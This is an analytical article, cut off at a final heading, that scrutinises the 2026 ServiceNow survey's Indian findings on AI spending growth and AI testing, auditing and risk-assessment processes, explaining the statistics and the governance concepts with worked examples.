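# AI spending and AI governance in Indian companies: what the 2026 ServiceNow survey found and how far other evidence bears it out

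## The report, its publisher and the terms it uses

The Enterprise AI Maturity Index is a yearly survey in which ServiceNow, an American software company, asks managers how their organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. ServiceNow published the worldwide results of the 2026 edition, its third, on 9 June 2026, followed by releases for Germany and Australia in July, Singapore in August and India on 8 September. In the Indian release, ServiceNow reported a large rise in AI spending and a small share of companies with checks on their AI, and interpreted these findings as a gap between ambition and governance. How well the survey supports that interpretation depends partly on who answered it, who paid for it and what its terms mean.

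Both headline findings come from ServiceNow's *India's enterprise AI investment surges 119%* (2026), which reports that enterprise investment in AI in India grew 119% in a single year, against 110% worldwide, and that 22% of Indian enterprises had processes for AI testing, auditing and risk assessment. It also reports that 54% of Indian organisations were deploying AI agents and 11% had moved to autonomous workflows.

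### The survey and its sample

The research firm ThoughtLab ran the survey. ServiceNow mostly calls this a partnership, but its German release, *Die KI-Welle rollt* (2026), says that ThoughtLab conducted the study on ServiceNow's behalf. The respondents were 4,500 executives in 19 countries and 12 industries, according to ServiceNow's web page of worldwide results, *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2026* (2026). Of these, 350 were in India and 250 in Germany. The questions covered seven subject areas, or pillars: vision and leadership, management and culture, data modernisation, governance, talent and skills, AI-enabled workflows, and value creation. Struble (2026), a ServiceNow research manager, lists these pillars in *New research* and reports that the company surveyed 2,000 employees for the first time.

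The employee responses in the worldwide survey are useful because employees often disagree with their bosses. ServiceNow's worldwide page reports that 53% of employees were unimpressed with how their leaders handled the move to AI, and describes a growing gap between how ready leaders think they are and what their teams experience. The Indian release has no employee figures and names only senior leaders as respondents. The Indian percentages are therefore leaders' accounts of their own companies, and a survey of this kind does not involve inspecting test reports or audit files.

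The 2026 survey is an executive survey, a common type that covers managers at chosen companies, usually large ones, rather than a random sample of all firms. The results of such surveys depend heavily on how the organisers chose the companies. The 2026 press releases and web pages give less information about this than ServiceNow's white paper from the year before, *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2025* (2025), which ends with an appendix on respondents and method.

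| Detail | 2025 white paper | 2026 press releases and web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Research firm | Oxford Economics | ThoughtLab |
| Leaders surveyed | 4,473 in 16 countries | 4,500 in 19 countries |
| Respondents in India | 511 | 350 |
| Industries | 11, with a count for each | 12, without counts |
| Seniority | 48% top executives, 52% directors to senior vice-presidents | "Senior leaders" or "executives" |

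The 2026 releases and web pages also do not give the survey dates, company sizes, respondents' job titles, recruitment method or exact question wording, or whether answers were weighted (adjusted for how much each one counts). Some of this may be in the 2026 white paper, which the releases link to, or in a separate fact sheet for India, which the Indian release links to. The Indian release's note on method still contains the words "Singapore fact sheet", apparently left over from the August release. The 2025 appendix also lacked company sizes and the recruitment method.

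The dates are the easiest of these gaps to narrow. *5 ways AI innovation leaders beat the competition* (Short, 2026), an article by a ServiceNow executive, quoted results from the index on 5 May 2026. ThoughtLab had presumably finished questioning the executives by then, so the Indian figures would have been at least four months old when ServiceNow released them.

The lack of information on company size is a bigger gap. An Indian enterprise with 300 staff and one with 300,000 face very different tasks in governing AI, and the release does not show which kind is more common among the 350. Recruitment also matters, because companies that already buy from ServiceNow might answer differently from companies that do not. The survey was not confined to enthusiasts, since ServiceNow's *Singapore agentic AI adoption doubled in 2026* (2026) puts the worldwide share of organisations with no progress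 on advanced AI at 11%.

How ThoughtLab weighted the answers affects the comparison between India and other countries. If it simply averaged all the answers, Indian responses carry about 8% of the weight in the "global" figure of 110%, and that figure reflects the mix of countries it surveyed. In 2025, India made up about 11% of the sample.

ServiceNow's paraphrases of the survey questions differ. In the Indian release, companies have processes for testing, auditing and risk assessment "in place". Short writes that they have "implemented" them. ServiceNow's *Australia’s AI investment surges, yet governance is holding productivity back* (2026) mentions only "testing or auditing". A company that tests its AI but never audits it could truthfully answer yes to the Australian version and no to the Indian one. All three paraphrases probably describe the same question, but its exact wording is needed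 to establish what the managers were agreeing to.

### What ServiceNow sells

ServiceNow sells subscriptions to a platform that large organisations use to run internal work such as IT support, human resources and customer service. AI is central to its plans. At a meeting with financial analysts in May 2026, ServiceNow (2026) set a target of more than $30 billion in subscription revenue by 2030 and forecast that AI products would make up over 30% of the annual value of its contracts.

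One of those products is AI Control Tower, which keeps track of the AI an organisation uses. According to Fortune (2026), the software finds and catalogues every model, agent and data set, including those on other companies' clouds, checks them for errors, bias and breaches of policy, and shows costs and returns on a single screen. ServiceNow was offering it free for one year, a stated value of $2 million. The trade site APMdigest lists risk assessment among the product's functions, along with five ready-made sets of controls that follow EU law and guidance from NIST, the American standards institute. ServiceNow's product page lists "AI Risk and Compliance Management" as part of the package. A manager who answers no to the survey's governance question is therefore reporting that the company lacks much of what ServiceNow sells.

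The company is open about the connection. It announced an expanded AI Control Tower on 5 May 2026, the same day Short published an article reporting that only 20% of organisations worldwide had implemented AI testing, auditing and risk assessment. The worldwide results page ends with advice to bring operations together on one AI platform that serves as a "control tower for business reinvention". ServiceNow describes itself in almost the same words at the foot of its press releases.

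The Indian release applies the same idea to governance. ServiceNow argues that a company whose workflows are not connected lacks a "single layer" from which to monitor, audit or govern its AI. The news agency IANS (2026) left out the condition about unconnected workflows and reported the company as saying that no such layer exists. Both versions are arguments, not survey results. Alongside the argument, the release reports that 18% of Indian organisations had replaced fragmented old systems with an integrated platform, but it does not compare how well they and the rest govern their AI.

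The argument still has some merit, because nobody can audit a system they do not know about, and a company with dozens of AI tools across its departments needs a list of them before it can do much else. But that list can be a spreadsheet, and the company can test its models with ordinary statistical software and hire an outside auditor. The standard references on AI governance do not call for a single platform, though ServiceNow has an obvious commercial interest in readers believing they need one. That interest is a reason to judge the 22% figure separately from the remedy ServiceNow attaches to it. It is not evidence that the figure is wrong, since ThoughtLab asked the questions and the managers answered them.

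The outside endorsement in the Indian release also warrants caution because it comes from a partner at Deloitte India, and Deloitte is a business partner of ServiceNow. Deloitte's *Transformation as a Living Discipline* (2026) announces a report on workflow automation that the two firms produced together. Lichtenberg (2026) is more detached. *Inside ServiceNow's AIQ data, the widest gap between AI leaders and laggards* covers a conference talk in which Diana David, ServiceNow's director of futures, presented the index and recommended AI Control Tower. Lichtenberg points out that ServiceNow produces the index and employs David.

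### Governance, risk assessment, testing and auditing

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how its people may use AI and finds out whether the AI works as intended. Two documents from 2023 describe what this involves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, and outside bodies can certify that a company meets them. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance built around four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

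Suppose an Indian lender uses an AI model to screen applications for personal loans. The model calculates a score from the application form, bank statements and credit history. The lender approves applications that score above one cut-off and refuses those below a lower one, and a loan officer reviews the rest. Governance starts with deciding whether a person must review an application before the lender refuses it, which manager is responsible for the model, and how an applicant can contest a refusal.

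Risk assessment means judging what harm the system could do before it is launched. The lender's staff would ask who could be harmed, how badly and how likely that is. The model may have been trained mostly on data from salaried borrowers and so misjudge street traders with irregular incomes. A postal code may act as a stand-in for religion or caste. The model may also approve too many risky loans, losing the lender money. Staff record the results in a risk register, which lists each possible harm with its estimated likelihood and severity, a planned response and the name of the person responsible. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to keep records of its AI risk assessments and, separately, to assess the consequences for individuals and society. In NIST's framework, most of this work falls under "map".

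Testing means trying the system out, both before launch and while it is in use. Suppose the lender runs the model on the files of 10,000 past borrowers, 9,000 of whom repaid. The model would have refused 900 of those who repaid, or 10%, which the lender may find tolerable. But splitting the result by sex might show that the model would have refused 300 of the 1,500 women who repaid (20%) and 600 of the 7,500 men (8%), a difference the overall figure hides. The test also cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid, because the lender knows how loans turned out only for people who received one. A proper test report would record the data, the measures, the pass marks fixed in advance, the results for each group and limits such as this one. NIST puts such work under "measure" and asks organisations to document their test data, metrics and tools. ISO/IEC 42001 has a matching control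 on verifying and validating AI systems.

Auditing means examining the system and its records against a standard, which might be the lender's own credit policy, ISO/IEC 42001 or a regulator's rules. The auditor should be someone who did not build the model. An auditor might pull 200 loan decisions from the last quarter and check whether each has a recorded reason, whether an officer actually reviewed the borderline cases, and whether the version of the model now in use is the one the data scientists tested. The auditor then writes a report that sets out the standard, the sample, the failures found and a deadline for fixing each. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals by impartial auditors. NIST's framework does not formally require audits, but it recommends regular assessment by independent experts or by staff outside the development team.

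A company can do any one of these without the others. The lender's data scientists might test the model every month even though nobody has written down what harm it could do, or the lender might keep a risk register that no auditor has compared with actual decisions. The survey combines all of these practices in a single item.

### AI agents and autonomous workflows

An AI agent is a system that takes actions in other software without a person directing each step. At the lender, an agent might detect that a bank statement is missing, request it from the applicant, fetch a credit report and enter a summary in the loan file before an officer makes the decision. The loan-scoring model is not an agent, because it only returns a number that other software or a person acts on.

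In an autonomous workflow, AI carries out a business process of several steps from start to finish. The lender would have one if software took in the application, verified the documents, scored the applicant, decided, sent the letter and released the money. David, as quoted by Lichtenberg, describes these workflows as "not checked by human beings at every step", so people could still check some steps or review a sample afterwards.

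Companies can use agents widely without coming close to this. In Singapore, for which ServiceNow gives a fuller breakdown, 51% of enterprises had adopted agentic tools, but only 10% had redesigned processes so that AI completed them end to end. The largest group, 33%, used AI to help individual employees with daily tasks.

AI systems that do more by themselves need broader checks. For the scoring model, the lender mainly needs to know whether the scores are accurate and fair. For an agent, it also needs to know which files the agent can open, what it can change and who can stop it. In the 2025 white paper, Dorit Zilbershot, a ServiceNow executive, described the move to agents as a shift from a human "in the loop", who is involved in every step, to a human "on the loop", who supervises and steps in only when necessary. Zilbershot also warned that one agent's error can cascade through connected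 processes. At the lender, if an agent misread a monthly income as a yearly one, the mistake would carry through to the score, the decision and the letter, and in an autonomous workflow the applicant might be the first person to notice.

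## What the 119% rise in spending measures

The 119% refers to growth in what companies spend on AI for their own use, not in what investors put into AI start-ups. It could be either the average of the growth rates that individual companies reported or the growth in their combined spending. These can differ widely, and ServiceNow does not say in the Indian release which one it means. The best clue is in the German release, where ServiceNow writes that AI spending rose 118% "im Durchschnitt" (on average). That suggests an average of companies' growth rates, although ServiceNow might have used the phrase loosely to describe a total.

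### Average growth and total growth

Suppose a survey covers two companies. One raises its AI spending by 20%, from 100 to 120, and the other by 300%, from 1 to 4. Their average growth rate is 160%, but their combined spending grows by only about 23%, from 101 to 124. The average is much higher because the small company counts for half of it, even though it has very little effect on total spending.

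An average can also be high when most companies' increases are much smaller. If nine companies out of ten raise their AI spending by 30% and the tenth raises it by 920%, the average increase is 119%. ServiceNow's page of worldwide results says that "spending more than doubled in a single year", but in this example only one company in ten has doubled its spending. Whether the combined total has doubled depends on how much that company was spending relative to the others. The median, the growth rate of the company in the middle of the ranking, would be 30%. It would be a better guide to the ordinary Indian enterprise, but ServiceNow gives no median in its releases.

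The most extreme growth rates usually come from companies that have only just started. A survey of firms in the euro area shows how much newcomers can move an average. As Mouabbi and Stumpner report in *Entreprises françaises* (2026), firms questioned in the second quarter of 2025 had put an average of 1.8% of their past year's investment into AI. In the fourth quarter, firms planned to put in 9.1% over the coming year, about five times as much. The share of firms investing in AI at all went from 30% to 79%, which accounts for a factor of 2.6. Among the firms that did invest, AI's share went from 5.9% to 11.6%, a factor of about 2. (The comparison sets past spending against plans, which firms may not carry out.)

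A company that spent nothing on AI last year has no growth rate, because calculating one would mean dividing by zero. A company that paid for a small pilot last year and a full system this year can report growth of 500% or more. ThoughtLab had to decide how to treat both kinds of company, and its choice could easily shift a country's average by more than nine percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the money companies had already spent. ServiceNow describes the German rise as one for the current year, but managers had probably answered by early May, so many were reporting partly on money they still intended to spend. ServiceNow's wording also differs by country: "investment" in India, "spend" in Australia and "budgets" in Singapore. A company can budget for an AI project and later postpone it.

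### India beside other countries

India's 119% rise is high for the survey but below Saudi Arabia's 124%, reported by Middle East AI News, which also gives 105% for the United Arab Emirates. ITPro's *UK firms still can't master the basics* gives 102% for Britain. The other figures below come from ServiceNow's releases. The last column shows a calculated margin of error, the range that chance in sampling alone would produce at 95% confidence. ServiceNow has not released the spread of answers needed to calculate this, so I assumed a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) of 100 percentage points.

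| Place | Rise in AI spending | Leaders surveyed | Margin of error if the standard deviation is 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 124% | 100 | ±20 points |
| India | 119% | 350 | ±10 points |
| Germany | 118% | 250 | ±12 points |
| Australia | 115% | 350 | ±10 points |
| Europe and the Middle East | 113% | not given | |
| World | 110% | 4,500 | ±3 points |
| Singapore | 108% | 200 | ±14 points |
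| United Arab Emirates | 105% | 100 | ±20 points |
| Britain | 102% | not given | |

India's 119% growth rate is nine percentage points above the worldwide rate of 110%. At the Indian rate, 100 rupees of spending the year before becomes 219 rupees, about 4% more than the 210 rupees it becomes at the worldwide rate. ServiceNow's Australian release mistakenly describes 115% growth as "5% above the global average", when the gap is five percentage points.

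Whether a nine-point lead could be due to chance depends on how much the companies' answers varied. The margin of error for an average is 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of answers. If half of the 350 Indian companies had raised their spending by 19% and half by 219%, the average would be 119% and the standard deviation 100 points. The margin would then be 10 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. In the earlier example, with nine companies in ten at 30% and one at 920%, the standard deviation is 267 points and the margin is 28. If nearly all the companies had answered between 110% and 128%, the margin would be below one point and the lead would be real, at least for a random sample.

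The last of these cases is hard to believe. Companies took up AI at different times and have different budgets, so their growth rates should vary widely. A standard deviation of 100 points is therefore a fairly cautious guess. If it is right, samples of these sizes would differ by chance about as much as the seven country figures in the table do, even if every country had the same true average. The ranking of countries may therefore contain no information. ThoughtLab may also have surveyed a different mix of companies in each country, which the margins do not take into account.

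### Checking the figures against IT budgets

Other spending figures from the same survey can help test whether the growth rates could be totals. ServiceNow reports in its Singapore release that AI accounts for 15.8% of IT budgets worldwide, that the share should reach about 20% by 2027, and that companies expect to raise AI spending by a further 81% next year.

If 15.8 of a worldwide IT budget of 100 goes on AI, growth of 81% raises AI spending to 28.6. For that to be 20% of the new IT budget, the whole budget would have to grow by 43% in a year, to 143. Non-AI spending would have to grow by 36%, from 84.2 to 114.4. It is hard to see why companies would spend a third more on ordinary laptops, licences and support contracts in one year.

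Published forecasts are far lower. Gartner (2026), a technology market research firm, expects worldwide IT spending to grow 14.2% in 2026. Its forecast for 2027 is 15%, as Gibson (2026) reports in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*. Even 15% is probably too high for the kind of company ServiceNow surveyed, because much of that growth comes from building data centres. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) breaks the forecast down in *全球IT支出明年首破7万亿美元，AI基础设施和内存涨价是两大推手*: spending rises 55.5% on data centre systems, 14.6% on software and 4.9% on IT services. Excluding data centre systems, spending grows about 9%. Some of the total growth is also inflation, since the price of computer memory has more than doubled in twelve months.

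If IT budgets grow 15% and AI's share of them goes from 15.8% to 20%, total AI spending grows by about 46%. If budgets grow only 9%, AI spending grows by about 38%. Either would be a very large rise for one year, but both are around half of the 81% that companies expect.

Gartner also forecasts that total AI spending worldwide will rise 47.5% in 2027, to $4 trillion. That rise is close to 46%, but probably by coincidence, because 59% of the money goes on infrastructure, much of it for cloud companies building data centres. The $4 trillion is more than half the size of Gartner's forecast for all IT spending, whereas the companies in ServiceNow's survey expect to spend a fifth of their IT budgets on AI.

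None of this means that ServiceNow's figures are wrong. If they are averages across companies, they fit together without any trouble. Consider two companies whose IT budgets each grow from 1,000 to 1,100:

| | AI spending this year | AI spending next year | Growth in AI spending | AI's share of the IT budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 280 | 344 | 23% | 28% to 31% |
| Second company | 40 | 96 | 140% | 4% to 9% |
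| Average of the two | | | 81% | 16% to 20% |
| Both added together | 320 | 440 | 37.5% | 16% to 20% |

This invented pair matches the worldwide results almost exactly, with AI's average share rising from 16% to 20% and AI spending growing by an average of 81%. Yet IT budgets grow by only 10%, and total AI spending by 37.5%. Averages of ratios do not have to add up the way totals do, so the worldwide figures are consistent if the 81% is an average of growth rates. The 110% and the 119% are probably averages of the same kind, as the German "im Durchschnitt" ("on average") also suggests.

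The mismatch has other innocent explanations, though they account for less of it. The 81% may cover one year and the change in share nearly two. But even if AI spending didn't grow at all in the second year, IT budgets would still have had to grow by about 20% a year. Some AI spending may also sit outside the IT budget. When a marketing department buys an AI tool from its own funds, the company's AI spending rises but AI's share of the IT budget doesn't. If much of the new spending is of this kind, AI spending could grow fast while its share of IT budgets grows slowly.

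For India, ServiceNow puts AI's share of the average IT budget at 16.6%, rising to 21.3% by 2027. Its Indian release doesn't forecast spending growth. If Indian companies expected AI spending to grow by the worldwide 81%, and the average shares also held for total spending, their IT budgets would have to grow by 41%. Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed more than 250 technology leaders at Indian enterprises and found that IT spending was likely to rise by about 6% to 8% in 2026. That is faster than Bain's projection for companies elsewhere, but far below 41%. With IT growth of 7% and ServiceNow's two shares, total AI spending in India would rise by about 37% over the coming year. This estimate assumes that Bain's rate continues into 2027 and that the average shares hold for total spending, which they may not if large and small companies differ.

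### What earlier editions found

The 2026 growth rates are also far higher than those in ServiceNow's earlier surveys. In the 2025 edition, which Oxford Economics carried out, ServiceNow reported that executives expected their AI investment to rise by about 8.6% on average in the next fiscal year. A year later, leaders reported a rise of 110%. *Enterprise AI Maturity Index 2024* (2024) reported that 79% of organisations had increased their AI investment, by an average of 8.7%, and that 81% planned a further increase of about 9%.

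Companies may have spent much more than they expected. AI agents became far more capable over that year, and many budgets drawn up in early 2025 must have looked too low by the end of it. But it is hard to explain a rise nearly 13 times as large as the forecast this way, and earlier budget shares make it harder. In the 2024 edition, AI already took 15% of technology budgets, or about $8.7 million a year at an average organisation. Two years later, the worldwide share was 15.8%. If total AI spending had risen 110% in the second of those years while IT spending rose 14.2%, AI's share would have to have fallen by almost half, to about 8.6% in 2025, and then nearly doubled.

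TechNode Global reported falls in AI's share of technology budgets in the 2025 edition: 2.1% in India, 3% in Australia, 3.3% in Japan and 4% in Singapore. It is unclear whether these are percentages or percentage points, but even a fall of 2.1 points is much too small to explain the 119% rise. If total Indian AI spending rose 119% while IT budgets grew 7%, AI's share a year earlier must have been about 8%. A fall from 15% to 8% would be seven points. The 15% is a worldwide average, and India's share in 2024 may have been lower, though not obviously by that much.

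A change in the questions is at least as likely to explain the jump as a change in spending. The 2024 survey seems to have offered some answers in bands. One question about returns had the options "between 1 and 15%" and "greater than 15%", and the results on AI's share of technology budgets include a group expecting an increase of "over 15%". If the question on past spending had a similar top band, a company that had tripled its AI spending would have counted as only slightly above 15%, and the average could not have come near 110%. If ThoughtLab then asked for an exact percentage in 2026, a few very large answers could have pulled the average up. The 2024 survey also covered only organisations that already used AI, which leaves out some of the newcomers with the highest growth rates. ServiceNow has not explained the jump in its releases, and without the wording of both questions, a change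 in how they were asked remains a guess.

### What other budget surveys found

Surveys by other firms give lower figures for both growth and budget share. The research firm Verdantix (2025) asked 352 AI and IT leaders at large enterprises about their 2026 budgets. More than half projected an increase of 1% to 9%, and another 26% expected no change. The median was therefore a single-digit increase, close to the 8.6% in ServiceNow's 2025 edition.

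Excluding the companies that expected no change or single-digit growth leaves fewer than a quarter of the total. To bring the average up to 110%, this group would have to raise its AI budgets by more than 400%. That is arithmetically possible, but it is much more likely that the leaders in the Verdantix survey forecast cautiously and that some later went well beyond their forecasts. Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* (2026), which covers 306 senior executives in 38 countries, offers some support for this. It describes AI budgets as having "jumped significantly relative to last year" and growth as picking up again for 2027. The 2025 projections are therefore weak evidence of what companies actually spent in 2026, but still good evidence that few had planned to double their budgets.

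Surveys differ nearly as much on AI's share of IT spending. *The E/AI Index* (Bajarin, 2026) reports results from a panel of chief information and technology officers run by Creative Strategies, an American research firm. In May 2026, AI accounted for roughly 9% of their IT spending on average. ServiceNow's worldwide figure of 15.8% is more than one and a half times as high.

Some of this difference could come from who answers. Creative Strategies asks the people who run IT, who see the whole budget. ServiceNow's "senior leaders" may include heads of other departments, who know their own AI projects well but have only a rough idea of what the company spends on servers and networks. Company size and country also matter, and so does willingness to take part, since managers who are enthusiastic about AI have more reason to answer questions about it.

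The bigger problem may be what counts as AI spending. Say a company pays $1 million a year for customer service software, and at renewal the supplier adds an AI assistant and charges $1.05 million. One manager could honestly report $50,000 of new AI spending, while another could just as honestly report the full $1.05 million, because they now consider the software an AI product. According to Verdantix, companies expected most of their first wave of AI to arrive through updates to software they already had, and were increasingly folding AI money into broader budgets. Bajarin found that 69% of the panel had a dedicated AI budget, so at almost a third of companies somebody has to estimate the figure.

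Relabelling of this kind would raise both AI spending and AI's share of the IT budget without adding much to the company's total spending. So would moving money between budgets, which seems to be common. In Bajarin's panel, only about 28 cents of each additional dollar for AI came from growth in the IT budget. The other 72 cents came from existing software budgets, outside contractors, slower hiring and other sources within the company. An Indian company could therefore report that its AI spending doubled in a year when its IT budget grew by 7%, and much of the increase might be money it was already spending on something else.

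## What the 22% governance figure measures

The 22% is the share of surveyed Indian leaders, about 77 of 350, who said their company has processes in place for AI testing, auditing and risk assessment. ServiceNow describes the item a little more strictly in its Singapore release, as "formal processes", and in its German release, as "etablierte" (established) ones. An Indian company whose data scientists check each model in their own way, with nothing written down, could fit the Indian description but neither of the others.

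The item also combines three practices, so what the 22% means depends on how leaders interpreted it. If they said yes only when their company did all three, 22% is the minimum for each practice, and the true shares could be much higher. For example, if 60% of companies tested their AI, 60% audited it, 60% assessed its risks, and the three practices were unrelated, about 22% would do all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). A company that does one is probably more likely to do the others, so 60% for each is too high, but 30% or 40% is quite possible. If leaders said yes when their company did any of the three, 22% is the maximum for each practice.

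The figure also does not measure how much of a company's AI the processes cover. A bank that tests its fraud model but none of its 30 other AI tools could truthfully answer yes, and so could a bank that tests all of its AI.

### From testing processes to "governance frameworks"

ServiceNow first broadened the figure's meaning in the headline of its Indian release, which gives 22% as the share of enterprises with "the governance to match their AI ambition". *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026), a Press Trust of India story in The Pioneer, goes further and says that 22% of organisations had established "the necessary governance frameworks". The summary of Rediff's *Indian Enterprises Boost AI Investment But Face Governance Challenges* (2026), an edited version of the same story, calls the frameworks "adequate". The text of IANS's *India’s enterprise AI investment surges 119 pc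 but governance lags* (2026), however, keeps the narrow wording about testing, auditing and risk assessment.

The 22% figure mostly measures operational tools for AI governance, so it does not show that the other 78% of Indian firms have no governance at all, although The Pioneer's headline alone would suggest that. *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026), a report from the consulting firm BCG, puts operational tools such as risk assessments and registers in the bottom layer of AI governance, below policies and frameworks in the middle and ethical principles at the top. "Frameworks" therefore belong to a different layer from the one the survey item mostly covers.

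An insurer might have a written AI policy, a ban on putting customers' data into public chatbots, and a committee that approves every new AI tool. If nobody there tests the tools or audits how staff use them, the insurer still falls outside the 22%. It has some governance, though it is incomplete, perhaps seriously so.

Policies do seem to be more common than testing. In a presentation to bankers based on the previous year's index, ServiceNow (2025) reported that 73% of banks among its "Pacesetters", the highest-scoring organisations, had updated their data governance and security and created AI-specific policies, compared with 43% of other banks. Banks are used to writing policies, so the figures for other industries may be lower. Broad questions also get more positive answers. UKTN's *AI maturity is falling across the UK, new research reveals* (2025) says that 47% of British organisations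 reported strong progress on AI governance in the 2025 edition. In 2026, only 20% reported having the testing, auditing and risk processes. The questions were different, and "strong progress" is a much easier claim to make, so the lower figure doesn't mean that British governance collapsed.

India's 22% covers testing processes, and on that item India is two points ahead of the worldwide figure of 20%. The 2026 survey has a second governance item that is easy to confuse with it. ServiceNow's page of worldwide results reports that 26% of organisations have systems to manage governance and compliance, and comparing India's 22% with that figure would wrongly put India four points behind. Management systems are more common than testing processes worldwide but less common in Australia, where 17% of organisations have a system to manage and track governance and compliance and 23% have testing or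 auditing processes. ServiceNow's release gives no Indian figure for management systems. India's governance score of 55 out of 100, against 78 for Pacesetters in the Asia-Pacific region, is a separate measure.

### Behind other countries

AI governance in Indian companies could lag behind governance in other countries, behind the growth in AI spending, or behind what the risks require, and each claim needs its own evidence. The comparison with other countries is the easiest to check, and India is not behind most of them on the testing item. In the table below, the British percentage comes from ITPro and the number of British respondents comes from Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Spending Rose 102% Last Year*. The other figures come from ServiceNow, except the margins of error, which are calculated.

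| Place | Share with AI testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes | Leaders surveyed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 28% | 200 | ±6.2 points |
| Australia ("testing or auditing") | 23% | 350 | ±4.4 points |
| India | 22% | 350 | ±4.3 points |
| World | 20% | 4,500 | ±1.2 points |
| Britain | 20% | 250 | ±5.0 points |
| Germany | 16% | 250 | ±4.5 points |

With 350 answers from India, the 95% margin of error on the 22% figure is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 350), or about 4.3 points, where 0.78 is the share without the processes. If ThoughtLab had drawn its sample at random, the true Indian share would probably lie between about 18% and 26%. India's two-point lead over the world, equivalent to seven people in the Indian sample, is well within that margin.

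The margin of error for the difference between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For India and Singapore this combined margin is about 7.6 points, so Singapore's six-point lead could be due to chance. For India and Germany it is about 6.3 points, only just larger than India's six-point lead. Before rounding, India's lead could exceed that margin. It would be 6.8 points if the unrounded shares were 22.4% and 15.6%. Singapore's 12-point lead over Germany is much harder to attribute to chance, since their combined margin is about 7.7 points.

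Like the margins for spending growth, these margins leave out any error from an unrepresentative mix of companies. For example, if 40% of Indian banks and 15% of Indian manufacturers had the processes, a sample of 28% banks and 72% manufacturers would give 22%. A sample with 50% banks would give 27.5%, and one with 10% banks would give 17.5%. The mix alone accounts for this ten-point difference, which is larger than the gap between India and either Singapore or Germany. Surveying ten times as many leaders in the same mix would shrink the margin of error by about two-thirds but would not reduce the error from the mix.

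The margins of error also don't account for wrong answers. A head of sales may not know whether anyone audits the company's AI, and some leaders may say yes because saying no is embarrassing. If 15% of Indian companies had the processes and one in 12 leaders at the other companies wrongly said yes, the survey would show 22%. If leaders wrongly say yes more often in some countries than in others, the ranking could be wrong even with perfect samples.

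India also looks fairly ordinary on four related items. ("Legacy systems" are old software that is hard to connect to anything newer.)

| Item | India | World | Margin of error for India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI agents | 54% | 59% | ±5.2 points |
| Have autonomous workflows | 11% | 9% | ±3.3 points |
| Have replaced fragmented legacy systems with an integrated platform | 18% | 16% | ±4.0 points |
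| Have trouble with data accuracy, access and management | 74% | 71% | ±4.6 points |

The largest difference is in the use of agents, where India is five points behind, at the edge of what chance would produce. The other three differences are well within that range. Some of the labels are also less precise than they look. In India, 74% of leaders named data as the area "most in need of strengthening", while on the worldwide page 71% "struggle" with it. ServiceNow's figures for Germany and Australia are both 72%, so all of these probably come from one question. ServiceNow writes in the Indian release that 11% of organisations "have moved to" autonomous workflows, but *Future Signals* describes the worldwide 9% as having made "meaningful progress" in building them, so some of the 11% may still be building.

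So the survey gives no reason to think that Indian companies check their AI less than companies elsewhere, though it doesn't establish that they check it more. The table of countries includes only five of the 19 surveyed, so India's rank among all 19 could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

### Behind the growth in spending

The headline of the Indian release contrasts a 119% rise in spending with a 22% share of companies with checks. The first is a rate of change and the second is a level, so they cannot show which is growing faster. If 10% of Indian enterprises had these processes a year earlier, the share would have grown by 120%, slightly more than spending did. If 20% had them, it would have grown by only 10%. ServiceNow does not give the earlier figure in the release, so the gap may well have widened, but no measurement supports the "widening gap" in the Press Trust of India's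 story.

Even an earlier figure might not settle the matter. Struble reports that the share of organisations worldwide that had integrated AI across business functions fell from 30% in 2025 to 16% in 2026, while spending doubled. It would be odd if nearly half of the companies that had integrated AI had reversed this. The fall seems at least as likely to come from a change in the questions or in the mix of companies, as with the jump in reported spending growth. Such changes could also distort any year-on-year comparison of testing and auditing.

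ThoughtLab could run a better test with the answers it already has, by grouping the 350 Indian companies by how much their AI spending rose and comparing how many in each group have the processes. If the companies with the fastest-growing spending had the fewest checks, governance would be meaningfully lagging behind spending. It would also help to know whether most of the growth came from companies new to AI. A company that bought its first AI system six months ago has had little time to audit anything, so its lack of an audit process is weaker evidence of its attitude than the same lack at a company that has used AI for five years.

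### Behind what the risks require

Two figures from the Indian sample are enough to make the case for a governance gap, without comparing countries or growth rates. In the sample, 54% of organisations deploy AI agents and 22% have the testing, auditing and risk-assessment processes. Even if every company with the processes also deploys agents, 32% of the sample deploys agents without them. That is at least 59% of the companies that deploy agents, or 112 of about 189. If companies with agents are just as likely as the rest to have the processes, the share is 78%. The same calculation with the global figures gives at least 66%.

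India's figure is slightly above the worldwide one, but four out of five organisations worldwide lack this safeguard, so the comparison is not reassuring.

The checks may also be concentrated in a small group of companies. *Using AI* (Ramzipoor, 2026), an article for ServiceNow, reports that more than half of Pacesetters, which make up 21% of the organisations surveyed, test AI agents and assess their risks before using them in production. If this is the same survey item as the worldwide 20%, then at most about 12% of the other organisations have these processes. Testing each agent separately can also miss failures that appear only when one agent acts on another's output.

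How much this gap matters depends on what the agents do. An agent that drafts meeting notes for one manager needs much less testing than one that pays suppliers or rejects loan applications. Many companies use agents mostly for lighter work. In Germany, ServiceNow found that 46% of companies used agents only as personal assistants in individual departments, and Compare the Cloud says British companies largely use them to help individual employees. Even light use can be risky, though. In the Indian release, ServiceNow points out that every agent has access to data, systems and decisions, and an agent that only summarises documents may be able to open the payroll.

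Some companies without special processes for AI check it in other ways. The IT department may test an AI tool as it would any new software, the security team may review which files the tool can reach, and the supplier has probably tested the underlying model. A strict manager might still answer no to the survey question. But ordinary software tests are a poor substitute for AI-specific processes, because they check whether a program gives the expected output for a given input, and an AI agent can give different outputs for the same input. The supplier's tests also don't cover the company's own customers and records.

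The survey is good evidence that many Indian companies use AI agents without AI-specific checks, but weak evidence of how much harm this could cause. Judging that would require knowing which systems make consequential decisions and how many of those are untested. A 22% share would be alarming if the untested systems approved loans, but fairly harmless if they wrote emails.

### Whether the low use of autonomous workflows shows caution

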